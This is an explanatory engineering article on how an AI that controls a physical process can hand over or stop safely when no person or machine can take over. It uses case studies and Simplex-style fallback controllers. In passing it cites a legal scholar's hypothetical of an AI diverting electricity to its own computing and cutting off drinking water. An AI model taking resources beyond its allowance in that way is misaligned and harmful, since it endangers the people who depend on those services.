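# Handing over control from a critical AI when no one else can take it

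## What a handover needs, and how an AI becomes irreplaceable

Some AI systems control physical processes that can't be left unattended, such as a car in traffic, an aircraft in flight or a chemical plant. Such a system may still have to stop, for example because it has broken down or its owner orders it to. Ordinarily a person or another machine then takes control. The harder case is when no person or machine can. The questions then are whether the AI can give up control safely at all, and what its designers, operators and overseers should do.

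A distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points, shows how an AI can become irreplaceable. At a Japanese plant then owned by the chemical company JSR, rain and snow upset one column so easily that conventional automation could not run it, so operators set the valves by hand, relying on experience. In January and February 2022, an AI did that work for 35 days without a break. Yokogawa (2022), the automation company that built the system, reported that people only had to monitor it. Skilled operators no longer had to control the column by hand around the clock, which the company described as a safety benefit. After almost a year of testing, the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, agreed to adopt the AI officially. By then, according to Yokogawa (2023), operators no longer had to make any manual inputs.

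Suppose that on a winter night some years later the plant has to switch the AI off, and nobody on shift has ever run the column by hand. This scene is invented, and the real column has interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions), emergency shutoff equipment and planned responses to an AI malfunction. But shutoff equipment can only stop the process, so the outcome depends on how safe the column is once stopped and how soon someone who can run it arrives.

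The Japanese column is no longer an isolated case. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) describes several AI agents that directly control acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Operators there intervene by hand much less than before, according to *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* (Engineer Live), although the plant has kept its existing interlocks.

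### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Whatever senses a process and acts on it to keep it within limits: a person, a program or an AI | The AI that sets the column's valves |
| Handover | The transfer of control from one controller to another, with the information and authority needed to use it | An operator takes over the valves, knowing the current liquid levels and with the right to change them |
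| Successor | The person or machine meant to take over from the AI | An operator who has run the column by hand |
| Fallback | What a system does when it can no longer use its main controller | A car brakes to a halt when its automated driving fails |
| Safe state | A condition in which the process stays acceptably safe without active control | A parked car with its brake on |
| Grace time | How long a process can go without control before it is too late to prevent harm | The minutes before a filling tank is certain to overflow |
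| Graceful degradation | Giving up functions or performance in steps while keeping the functions that prevent harm | An engine's "limp-home" mode, which lets a trip continue at low speed |
| Fail-safe | Going to a safe state after a fault | A fuel valve that a spring closes when the power fails |
| Fail-operational | Continuing to perform the critical function after a fault | Steering with two motors, either of which can steer the car alone |

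Whether a design is fail-safe depends on the fault. IAEA's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), a glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency, ties the word to a stated failure in a stated situation, because the same equipment can fail safely in one way and dangerously in another. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, turn this into a formula. For each combination of faults *f* they give the system a value *o(f)*:

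- 1 if the system still performs its function and is in a safe state;
- 0 if it has stopped performing its function but is in a safe state;
- −1 otherwise.

A system with the value 0 is fail-safe. A system with the value 1 is fail-operational if it performs at least as well as a fault-free system should, and "fail-degraded" if it performs less well. (Some other writers use "fail-operational" for both.)

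Their example is electronic steering with two motors. After a fault, motor A stops exerting any force, which makes it fail-safe. If motor B can supply all the force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B can supply only part of it, the steering is at best fail-degraded. Without motor B, shutting off motor A would leave a moving car with no steering. An AI that shuts itself down cleanly after a fault is fail-safe in the same way as motor A, but the liquid in the column may still be rising.

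The definition of "safe state" above is stricter than some official ones. The IADC Lexicon's *Safe State*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, cites a note in the international technical report ISO/TR 12489 that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the process. A hovering drone is safe in that sense, but such a state doesn't help a controller that has to leave without a successor. Road-vehicle rules use the related term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated vehicle enters when it cannot finish a trip. Stolte and colleagues point out that this condition is not necessarily safe, since the remaining risk may still be too high.

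The IAEA glossary defines an older, related term, "grace period", as the time during which a plant's safety functions hold after an accident without any action by staff. Automatic equipment may keep working throughout. Grace time, as defined above, applies when nothing is controlling the process, so it can be much shorter. It also ends before the harm occurs. For a car heading towards a stationary lorry, it ends when the brakes can no longer stop the car in the distance left.

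### Five things a successor needs

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for judging robots and other AI systems that act physically, warns that an emergency button or takeover screen gives little protection if the operator lacks information, training, physical access or time. It also calls for testing takeovers under realistic workloads. Together, these points imply that whoever takes over, whether a person or a machine, needs five things: skill, time, information, authority and spare capacity.

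Skill means the ability to keep this particular process, as it is today, within its limits. Before the AI took over, operators at the Japanese plant adjusted critical valves by hand to hold the liquid levels in the column, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Someone who did that in 2021 might struggle to do it now, because the plant has since made modifications during a maintenance shutdown. The same AI model stayed in use afterwards. The AI also used 40% less steam than manual control had. A person taking over might therefore have to run the column in a way that no person has run it, or first return it to the old way of operating.

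Takeover time is the time from the request to take control until the successor controls the process adequately. It includes noticing the request, reaching the controls, working out what is happening and waiting for the process to respond. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, calls for a defined transition and a limit on the delay, and adds that an alert alone does not establish safety. For example, there may be no one in the control room to hear an alarm.

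*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what a handover should communicate: the current state, the hazard detected, the task under way, the system's limitations, the actions available and the time left to respond. For the column, the current state would have to include valve changes the AI has just made whose effects haven't appeared yet. An operator who sees only the present levels might try to correct a problem that those changes are already fixing.

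To have authority, the successor needs formal permission to act, and the control system has to accept the successor's commands and stop accepting the AI's. The same framework calls for a record of who or what was in control, when that changed and whether the recipient actually took over. Without this record, each party may expect the other to act.

Spare capacity is the easiest requirement to overlook. An operator who could run the column on a quiet night may not be able to while answering alarms from three other units. A backup computer needs free processing power and enough electricity to do the extra work. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards, reports and research papers into six groups. One group covers continuous monitoring of human and robot performance, and the paper's example is a system that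 detects an operator's fatigue and adjusts its work.

None of the five makes up for the lack of another. A controller is irreplaceable when no successor has all of them in the time available. Even a simple program can be irreplaceable if the only person with the password is on a long flight.

### Irreplaceable for seconds, for hours or permanently

A driver who is reading while the car drives itself has the skill and authority to take over but does not know what is on the road ahead, so the AI is irreplaceable for some seconds. If the one operator who can run the column by hand lives three hours away, the AI is irreplaceable for three hours. It is permanently irreplaceable if waiting will never produce a successor, for example because nobody has the skill any more, or because the process is too fast for people, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says of many events involving contact,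 balance or collision. Even this is not strictly permanent, because someone could train or build a successor.

The kind of fallback needed depends on how long the gap lasts. One that keeps a car in its lane for ten seconds is enough for the distracted driver but useless for the column.

An AI can move from one kind to the next without anyone deciding that it should. Companies bring AI into jobs that conventional automation could not do, so the only alternative from the start is a skilled person, and skilled people leave. In Yokogawa's 2022 announcement, JSR's production manager described an ageing workforce and a lack of people to replace it. instrumentation.co.za's *Engineers, AI and the risk of cognitive surrender* (2026) describes plants where many experienced operators have already retired, leaving fewer and less experienced people. That article is an opinion piece, and neither source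 measures how many plants can no longer run a process by hand, but they do make the shift in the example plausible.

### The basic test

An AI can safely give up control if a successor can take over within the grace time, or if something can first bring the process to a state that stays safe until a successor can take over.

Let *T* be the takeover time, *G* the grace time and *D* how long the process stays safe in the state it has reached, all counted from the moment the AI gives up control. A direct handover requires *T* ≤ *G*. A handover through a safe state requires *D* ≥ *T* and a working controller, possibly the AI itself, to bring the process to that state. If the AI is permanently irreplaceable, *T* is unlimited, so *D* must be unlimited too.

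Suppose that if the column's valves are left where they are, it becomes too late to prevent harm after 20 minutes, and that the nearest able operator needs three hours to take over. A direct handover would fail. The AI can still give up control safely if the shutoff equipment can bring the column to a condition that stays safe for two days, but not if that condition lasts only two hours. If the AI has enough warning to call the operator and keep control for three more hours, it can hand over directly, because *T* is almost zero by the time it leaves.

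*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes a close parallel for cars with no human driver. Within a set interval after a fault, the car must switch from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state or minimal risk condition, without creating new hazards for its occupants or other road users. The paper also distinguishes the fallback promised in a design from the fallback that evidence supports in a particular scene, since a blocked road shoulder can prevent a manoeuvre that works elsewhere. The column's figures also depend on circumstances, so a value of *T* worked out for a fully staffed weekday is wrong for a snowy night.

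The test also explains why knowing that no other agent can take over isn't enough to decide whether the AI may leave. The process may not need another agent, because a simple device such as a spring-loaded valve may be sufficient. Or a successor may be available in an hour, in which case the AI can wait if it is still working properly. Staying can also do harm, since a controller acting on a false level reading can do more damage than no controller. When the process fails the test on both counts, leaving is dangerous, but staying may be more dangerous, so someone has to compare the two risks.

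### Four reasons for leaving

An AI may have to give up control because it has a fault, conditions have moved beyond those it was designed for, it has lost the service it runs on, or someone has ordered it to stop. The reason affects how much the AI can help with the handover.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as a repeating cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. A fault can occur in any of these steps. If it is in sensing or understanding, the AI has a wrong picture of the process and would pass wrong information to its successor. The successor then needs instruments that do not depend on the AI, and another device may have to bring the process to a safe state.

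McDermid and colleagues distinguish operation outside the intended conditions from failure, and they want the system to stay safe outside those conditions even where handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical. If it detects the change, an AI that is still working may control the process adequately for a while and give useful warning. Slow change is harder to detect. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner bodies, lists among the risks the gradual drift of the process models that industrial control relies on.

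Losing the service is the most abrupt of the four. An AI that runs in a distant data centre can be cut off in the middle of an action when the connection fails, without a final report or an orderly shutdown. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore says functions such as balance and braking should keep working locally when the network fails. Running the AI on site, an option Yokogawa began selling in February 2023, removes the dependence on a distant connection but not on the plant's own power supply.

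When someone orders a stop, the AI is usually still working and can help most, by describing the state of the process and bringing it to a safe state before control ends. But the order may be ambiguous. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), which deals mainly with software agents, distinguishes interrupting an agent from taking over its task, and raises the question of whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step. If a column's valve is half closed, the two choices could have very different results. Whether an irreplaceable AI should obey such an order is a separate question. If the overseers gave the order because they no longer trust the AI, they cannot rely on its help and have to plan as they would for a fault.

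## Finding a state that is safe without a controller

When no one can take over from an AI, the simplest solution is to put the system it controls into a state that stays safe without a controller. A parked car is in such a state. Other systems have a safe state that lasts only a few hours or is dangerous to reach, and an aircraft has none until it lands.

### How to look for a safe state

A process doesn't freeze when its controller stops, so the search starts with a list of what will keep changing.

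| What keeps changing | How it can cause harm after control ends |
|---|---|
| Motion | A loaded ship travels a long way after its engine stops |
| Heat | Nuclear fuel stays hot after the chain reaction ends |
| Pressure | Air leaks out of a brake that needs pressure to hold |
| Stored energy | A load hanging from a crane falls when the brake slips |
| Other people's actions | A driver fails to notice a stopped car and runs into it |

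The next step is to pick a candidate state, such as "heating off, valves closed", and estimate how long each item on the list would stay within its limits. The shortest of those times, *D*, is how long the state stays safe. For example, with its steam off, the distillation column might go a week before its pressure exceeded the limit, but on a winter night the water in its pipes would freeze after ten hours, so *D* would be ten hours. Insulating the pipes would lengthen *D*, but strengthening the vessel would not.

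A state is also less safe if it relies on something that could stop, such as a pump, a battery or a supply of compressed air. The process has to be able to reach that state from its present condition, using equipment that still works after whatever fault made the AI leave.

### Four kinds of stop

Some of what belongs on the list lies outside the machine. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, distinguishes four kinds of stop:

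- **Simple**, as on an escalator. Anyone nearby can see the danger and press the button, and stopping is generally safe, although a sudden halt can injure riders.
- **Sequenced**, as in a chemical plant. Closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause the very release that the shutdown should prevent, so the steps have to follow a set order.
- **Networked**, as on a railway. Trains share track and signals, so stopping one changes what the others can safely do.
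- **Distributed**, as with AI agents that act through many tools, cloud services and other systems. Different organisations control different parts, and halting one part can leave the rest running.

A real case can combine several of these. An AI that runs a chemical plant from a distant data centre needs a sequenced stop for the plant and a separate, distributed stop for itself. Perez points out that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them. In one of his scenarios, an AI diverts electricity to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the AI doesn't bring the water back immediately, because the plants need days to recover.

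### A train that brakes

A train is among the easier systems to make safe without a controller. Its brakes can stop it, the rails keep it on its path, and it can stand still without using fuel. The remaining safety concerns are other trains, the passengers and the slope of the track.

Protecting a stopped train from other trains once took a lot of work. If a train stopped on the line, the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and clip small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver. Crews later got similar protection by clipping a wire across the two rails, Perez explains. The signalling system then registers that section of track as occupied and turns its signals to danger.

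Where a train stops also matters, because a stationary train full of frightened people may not stay safe for long. On current British carriages, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track.

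The slope led to a far worse accident at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a descending grade at Nantes, just over seven miles above the town. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked away, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

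The parked train looked safe but needed a running engine to hold it in place, and people switched the engine off for good reason. Enough hand brakes would have held the train without the engine.

### A car that stops in a live lane

A car can stop within seconds, and its parking brake needs no power. But a car stopped in a live lane can cause a rear-end collision or block an ambulance, and a whole fleet that stops at once can block a district. Designers therefore often program an automated car to leave the lane before stopping. This puts the car in a better place but requires more driving by a system that may have just failed or crashed.

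A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how badly the extra driving can go. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi that belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together what followed from the investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The times run from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

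- **0 seconds:** The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Its software wrongly registers a side impact.
- **1.78 seconds:** It comes to a stop with the pedestrian underneath.
- **1.83 seconds:** It begins to pull over, dragging her along the road at up to 7.7 mph.
- **Within 5 seconds:** Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving.
- **5.8 seconds:** Wheel slip triggers a fault response, and the car gradually slows.
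- **8.8 seconds:** It stops for good after dragging her about 20 feet, with a tyre on at least one of her legs.

The software never recognised that the car was dragging a pedestrian, although part of her legs remained visible to a side camera throughout, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The software stopped the car only because a wheel was slipping, and Koopman notes that the manoeuvre might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

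Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, the software either pulled over or stayed put, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It registered a side impact, so it began to pull over. An error in the car's map also contributed. Cruise later reported, citing an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, that the car had failed to recognise it was already in the outermost lane, where moving served little purpose.

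The manoeuvre was meant to reach a minimal risk condition, which, Koopman notes, the industry defines only as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car was already standing still at 1.78 seconds, and staying there was much safer for the person underneath than driving anywhere else. A car that has stopped on a railway crossing, however, should usually move. So whether a state is safe depends on the scene, and even a good place to stop is the wrong choice if the car does harm on the way there.

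Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every pedestrian is, including anyone underneath it, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. The wait would have been short here, since the staff connected within five seconds. It might still have led to the wrong decision, since Cruise's response team at first classed the accident as minor based on the remote staff's description. But the car could still have moved after waiting, whereas the harm from dragging the pedestrian could not be undone. Koopman also suggests that earlier criticism of stranded Cruise cars blocking traffic may have pushed the company towards a design that moved too readily.

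Cruise recalled the software in 950 driving systems and said that an updated car would have stayed where it was. NHTSA (2023), the US road-safety regulator, warned in its notice that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, that would mean from one such collision every two years to about five a year.

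### A robot that is balancing or carrying a load

A stationary car is at least stable, but a robot standing on two legs has to make constant small corrections to stay upright. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, no single response is safe for robots in every situation, because stopping at once can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with something.

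A rough calculation shows how little time there is. Treat the robot as a rigid pole with all its weight at a height *h* of 0.9 metres, and suppose its ankles go limp while it is leaning by a small angle *θ*₀. After *t* seconds the lean is roughly

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*/*τ*), where *τ* = √(*h*/*g*) ≈ 0.3 seconds.

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. A lean of one degree becomes 20 degrees in about 1.1 seconds. The robot has to catch itself before it tips too far, so the grace time is even shorter, and no person could take over that quickly.

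The robot is safe once it is lying or crouching on the floor, but it needs a working controller to get there. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore recommends a transition that depends on the task. A robot carrying a box might put it down before crouching, while one that is gripping someone's arm would have to let go first. Perez notes that machinery standards distinguish between a stop that cuts the power immediately and a controlled stop that cuts it only once the machine has stopped. A balancing robot needs a controlled stop, so whatever controls it during those last few seconds has to keep working despite the fault that disabled the main controller.

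Different hardware can solve part of the problem. Brakes that clamp an arm's joints when the power fails will stop it from dropping its load, although they may also keep it pressed against someone it has trapped. A robot on a wide, wheeled base can stop without falling over, unlike a two-legged one.

### A process plant that has to shut down in sequence

A plant can contain heat, pressure and unfinished chemical reactions, and dealing with one can make another worse. In a distillation column, for example, steam boils the liquid at the bottom and cooling water condenses the vapour at the top. If an operator cuts the steam and leaves the cooling on, the boiling dies down. But if the cooling stops while the steam stays on, the pressure rises because vapour keeps forming and no longer condenses.

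Engineers work out the right order in advance and build much of it into automatic equipment. Perez describes several layers, from an operator's response to an alarm, through automatic shutdown, to relief valves and physical containment. The automatic shutdown layer, called a safety instrumented system, uses sensors, logic and valves to bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. It is commonly designed so that losing power or a signal also moves the plant towards that state.

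With such a system, the AI could stop controlling the column at almost any moment, as long as the system doesn't depend on the AI. A safety system can be less independent than it looks. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant, later named Triton, that was designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. It was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI that can change the settings of its own safety system could disable that system by mistake.

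A shutdown system also acts only on the conditions its designers specified, and people have to catch the rest. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, staff attributed several high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with water in the pipes. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

### A reactor that stays hot

Control rods quickly stop the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to produce "decay heat". *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, by the plant's operator, TEPCO, attributes the 2011 accident in Japan to a failure to cool the reactors. Operators aim for a stable state called "cold shutdown", in which the water in the reactor is below 100 °C. To reach it, they have to inject coolant, lower the pressure and remove heat.

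How long a shut-down reactor stays safe without cooling equipment depends on the decay heat and the water available. Typical figures in Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* are about 7% of the earlier power immediately after shutdown, 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. A standard approximation for the fraction is

*P*(*t*)/*P*₀ ≈ 0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *s*)^(−0.2)],

where *P*₀ is the earlier power, *t* is the number of seconds since shutdown and *s* is how many seconds the reactor ran beforehand. For a reactor that had run for a year, this gives 0.47% after one day. The timeline in Westinghouse's *AP1000 Plant Passive Safety Systems and Timeline for Station Blackout* gives 0.5% after 36 hours for that company's AP1000 reactor, so 0.5% is a reasonable round figure for one day.

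For a reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts (MW), 0.5% is 15 MW, or 15 megajoules a second. It takes about 2.26 megajoules to boil away a kilogram of water that is already at 100 °C. The reactor therefore boils off

15 ÷ 2.26 ≈ 6.6 kilograms a second, or about 24 tonnes an hour.

At that rate, 500 tonnes of water last about 21 hours. Decay heat keeps falling, though, so the water would last about 25 hours. If it starts at 20 °C, heating it to boiling point adds roughly three more hours.

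These figures start a day after shutdown. If the 500 tonnes of water have to absorb the heat from the moment of shutdown, they last only about 14 hours by the same approximation. A controller that can stay for a day after shutdown gains about 11 hours from the same tank. Lasting 72 hours from shutdown would take about 1,600 tonnes.

Seventy-two hours is the period for which the AP1000 should need no action by operators after losing all electrical power. The IAEA lists its thermal power as 3,415 MW, so it has slightly more heat to remove than the reactor in the example. Westinghouse describes how the design does this without pumps:

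1. The control rods end the chain reaction.
2. Hot water rises and cold water sinks, which carries heat from the fuel to a large tank inside the steel containment vessel.
3. After about five hours the water in that tank starts to boil.
4. At about six hours, valves open and water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside of the vessel, cooling it.
5. The steam inside condenses on the cooled steel and drains back into the indoor tank, so the reactor can use the same water again.

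After 72 hours, staff have to start small diesel generators and pump more water up to the roof. The cooling can continue for as long as they keep doing this.

This is the manufacturer's account, and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, is more cautious. Its *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* notes that gravity and differences in density exert only weak forces, so a one-way valve, for instance, might stick. Design changes and tests reduced but did not eliminate uncertainty about how the passive systems perform, which is one reason the regulator also oversees some of the plant's powered backup equipment. The reactor also still needs some control during the 72 hours, because instruments have to detect the need for cooling and open valves, some of which run on batteries.

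Even so, the design makes a handover much easier. A successor has three days to arrive and then has to pump water, which is far simpler than running a reactor.

### An aircraft in flight

Aircraft are harder still, because most can't stop in the air, and those that can hover need constant control to do it. A well-balanced aeroplane may fly steadily for a while with nobody at the controls, but eventually it meets high ground, bad weather or other traffic, or runs out of fuel. It can stay safe without a controller only on the ground, so the controller has to land it before leaving, and landing is one of the controller's hardest tasks.

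Regulators face the same constraint. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration banned flights by the Boeing 737 MAX with immediate effect but, as Perez recounts, let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". The regulator no longer trusted the aircraft, but it had no safer way to end those flights.

Those aircraft had pilots. If an AI has to leave a pilotless aircraft in mid-flight, there may be no safe state within reach. Some spacecraft have the same problem. Some small aircraft carry a parachute big enough for the whole airframe, which is a rough substitute for a safe state, although nobody can then choose exactly where the aircraft comes down. Without a parachute, another controller has to fly the aircraft to the ground, but it can ignore the schedule, the passengers' comfort and the original destination, as long as it can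 reach somewhere to land.

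## Building a simpler controller to fall back on

If a process has no safe state within reach, something has to keep controlling it. That controller can be much simpler than the AI, because it only has to prevent harm until the process reaches a safe state or a successor takes over.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Then an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce run-time assurance, a family of methods in which a device checks a controller's commands during operation and overrides the dangerous ones. The F-16's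 system can't fly a mission or land, but its one manoeuvre was enough to prevent a crash. The controller that failed was a person, but the same arrangement works for an AI.

### How the Simplex architecture works

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture of the computer scientist Lui Sha. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with software that sorts lists. Suppose one sorting program is fast but too complicated to verify (to prove that it always works), and another is slow but verified. The fast program runs first, and it can reorder the items but not add, change or delete any. If a quick check finds that the list is still out of order, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The list is therefore always sorted correctly, and usually quickly.

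Physical processes are harder, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha solves this by checking whether the simple controller could still control the process after the command has taken effect.

A Simplex system therefore has a capable but unverified main controller (here the AI), a simple verified fallback, a monitor and a switch. They repeat the same steps in every control interval, which for a small robot may be a twentieth of a second:

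1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts what condition the process will be in at the end of the interval if the command goes ahead.
3. It checks whether the fallback could still prevent harm from there.
4. If so, the switch lets the command through. If not, the fallback takes over.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the check as predicting what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the fallback ran from then on. If the fallback can keep the process safe at the start, every command that passes the check leaves it able to do so one interval later. The process therefore stays safe however bad the AI's commands are, as long as the predictions are right. The same rule covers an AI that goes silent, provided the switch treats a missing command like a dangerous one.

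Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the whole system again, because the proof doesn't depend on how that controller works. This suits AI, which is hard to verify and which developers often update.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated, while its secondary software uses control rules from the older 747, which by then had been in use for over 25 years. When the normal software is flying the aircraft, it should stay within the conditions that the secondary software can handle.

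What the fallback controller must do depends on whether the main controller will return. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "recovery" controllers, which step in briefly and then return control, from "reversionary" controllers, which finish the remaining task in a simpler way. The F-16's system is a recovery controller, since it hands the aircraft back to the pilot once the ground is no longer a threat. An AI that has left for good can't take control back, so its fallback must be either a reversionary controller or a recovery controller whose manoeuvre ends in a safe state.

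### The recoverable set

The monitor's check in step 3 depends on the recoverable set, which contains all conditions of the process from which a given fallback controller can still prevent harm. A condition can be within the limits now and still fall outside this set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a condition "admissible" if it breaks no limit now, and "recoverable" if the fallback can keep the process within its limits from then on.

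Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything, but no braking system can save it. If the fallback can only brake, with a deceleration *b*, the recoverable set contains every combination of speed *v* and distance *s* for which

*v*² ≤ 2*bs*.

A car decelerating at 8 metres per second squared from 100 mph needs about 125 metres to stop. A fallback that could also steer might save the car from some positions where braking alone would fail.

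In viability theory, a branch of mathematics, the "viability kernel" is the set of conditions from which at least one possible controller could keep the process within its limits for ever. A fallback's recoverable set always lies inside the kernel and is usually smaller, because a simple controller can't recover from every condition that a better one could. Outside the kernel, a cleverer fallback doesn't help.

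For simple processes, engineers can work out the recoverable set in advance. For complicated ones, a computer can simulate the fallback from the predicted condition and check that the process stays within its limits and ends in a state already known to be safe, such as a standstill. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it gets less accurate the further ahead it runs.

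### How long a process can go without control

A one-line model shows what determines the time available. Let *x* be how far the process has drifted from where it should be, and suppose that

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u* + *d*.

The term *ax*, with *a* positive, means that the drift feeds on itself: the larger it is, the faster it grows. The controller pushes with a force *u* of at most *U* in either direction. Disturbances such as wind or rain push with a force *d* of at most *D*, which is smaller than *U*. (*D* was earlier the time that a safe state lasts. In this section it is the largest disturbance.)

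**When can the fallback still recover?** Suppose *x* is positive. The best the fallback can do is push back at full strength, so *u* = −*U*. In the worst case the disturbance pushes the other way, so *d* = *D*. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* − (*U* − *D*).

The drift shrinks only if *ax* is less than *U* − *D*. The same reasoning applies to negative *x*, so the fallback can recover only if

|*x*| < (*U* − *D*)/*a*.

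Beyond that point, the drift keeps growing even at full corrective force for as long as the disturbance stays at its worst. In his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) makes the general point that no controller of limited strength can stabilise an unstable system from every starting position.

**How long does it take to drift that far?** With nobody in control, *u* = 0. If the process starts exactly where it should be and the disturbance is at its worst, the drift after *t* seconds is

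*x*(*t*) = (*D*/*a*)(e^(*at*) − 1).

Setting this equal to (*U* − *D*)/*a* gives e^(*at*) = *U*/*D*, so the longest gap without control is

*t* = (1/*a*) ln(*U*/*D*).

If the controller is ten times as strong as the worst disturbance, ln(*U*/*D*) is about 2.3, and the gap depends only on *a*:

| Process | *a* (per second) | Drift doubles in | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-29, an experimental aircraft, at its most unstable | 6 | 0.12 seconds | 0.38 seconds |
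| The balancing robot from the previous section | 3.3 | 0.21 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| A fast process | 2 | 0.35 seconds | 1.15 seconds |
| A slow process | 0.001 | 12 minutes | 38 minutes |

The value of *a* for the X-29 comes from Stein, while the tenfold strength is an assumption in every row. Describing the aircraft and the robot accurately would take more complicated equations, so their figures are rough.

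A gap of 1.15 seconds is too short for a human to take over, but a program that acts every 0.05 seconds has 23 chances to respond. Thirty-eight minutes may be enough for a skilled operator who is in the building. If the operator lives three hours away, even the slow process needs a fallback.

The longest gap is the grace time for a process that starts with no drift, and the formula shows that grace time depends on who takes over. If an operator working the valves by hand can apply only a fifth of the AI's corrective force, *U*/*D* falls from 10 to 2, and the slow process allows 12 minutes instead of 38.

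The gap grows only with the logarithm of the controller's strength, *U*, so making the controller ten times stronger only doubles the gap. Halving *a* also doubles it. If *a* is negative, the process corrects itself and the drift never exceeds *D*/|*a*|. If that is within the limits, the process is already in a safe state. If *a* is positive but the drift causes harm at a value *L* below (*U* − *D*)/*a*, the gap shrinks to (1/*a*) ln(1 + *aL*/*D*).

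### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching to a fallback is abrupt and can jolt passengers or wear out machinery. A "control barrier function" allows a gentler correction. It is a quantity that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and it is allowed to shrink only slowly as it nears zero.

In the example, let *X* = (*U* − *D*)/*a* be the edge and *X* − *x* the distance left before the process reaches it. One possible rule is that the drift may grow no faster than *k*(*X* − *x*), where *k* is a positive constant. Allowing for the worst disturbance, the AI's command must then satisfy

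*u* ≤ *k*(*X* − *x*) − *ax* − *D*.

At the edge, the right-hand side equals −*U*, so the rule allows only full corrective force. In the middle, with *k* = 2*a* and a controller ten times as strong as the disturbance, the rule allows any command. In between, a computer picks the permitted command closest to the one the AI proposed.

For most real systems, nobody has a formula for *X*. A *backup* control barrier function doesn't need one. From each condition, a computer simulates the path the system would take under a fallback controller. It then restricts the AI's commands so that this path stays within the limits and ends in a small region already known to be safe.

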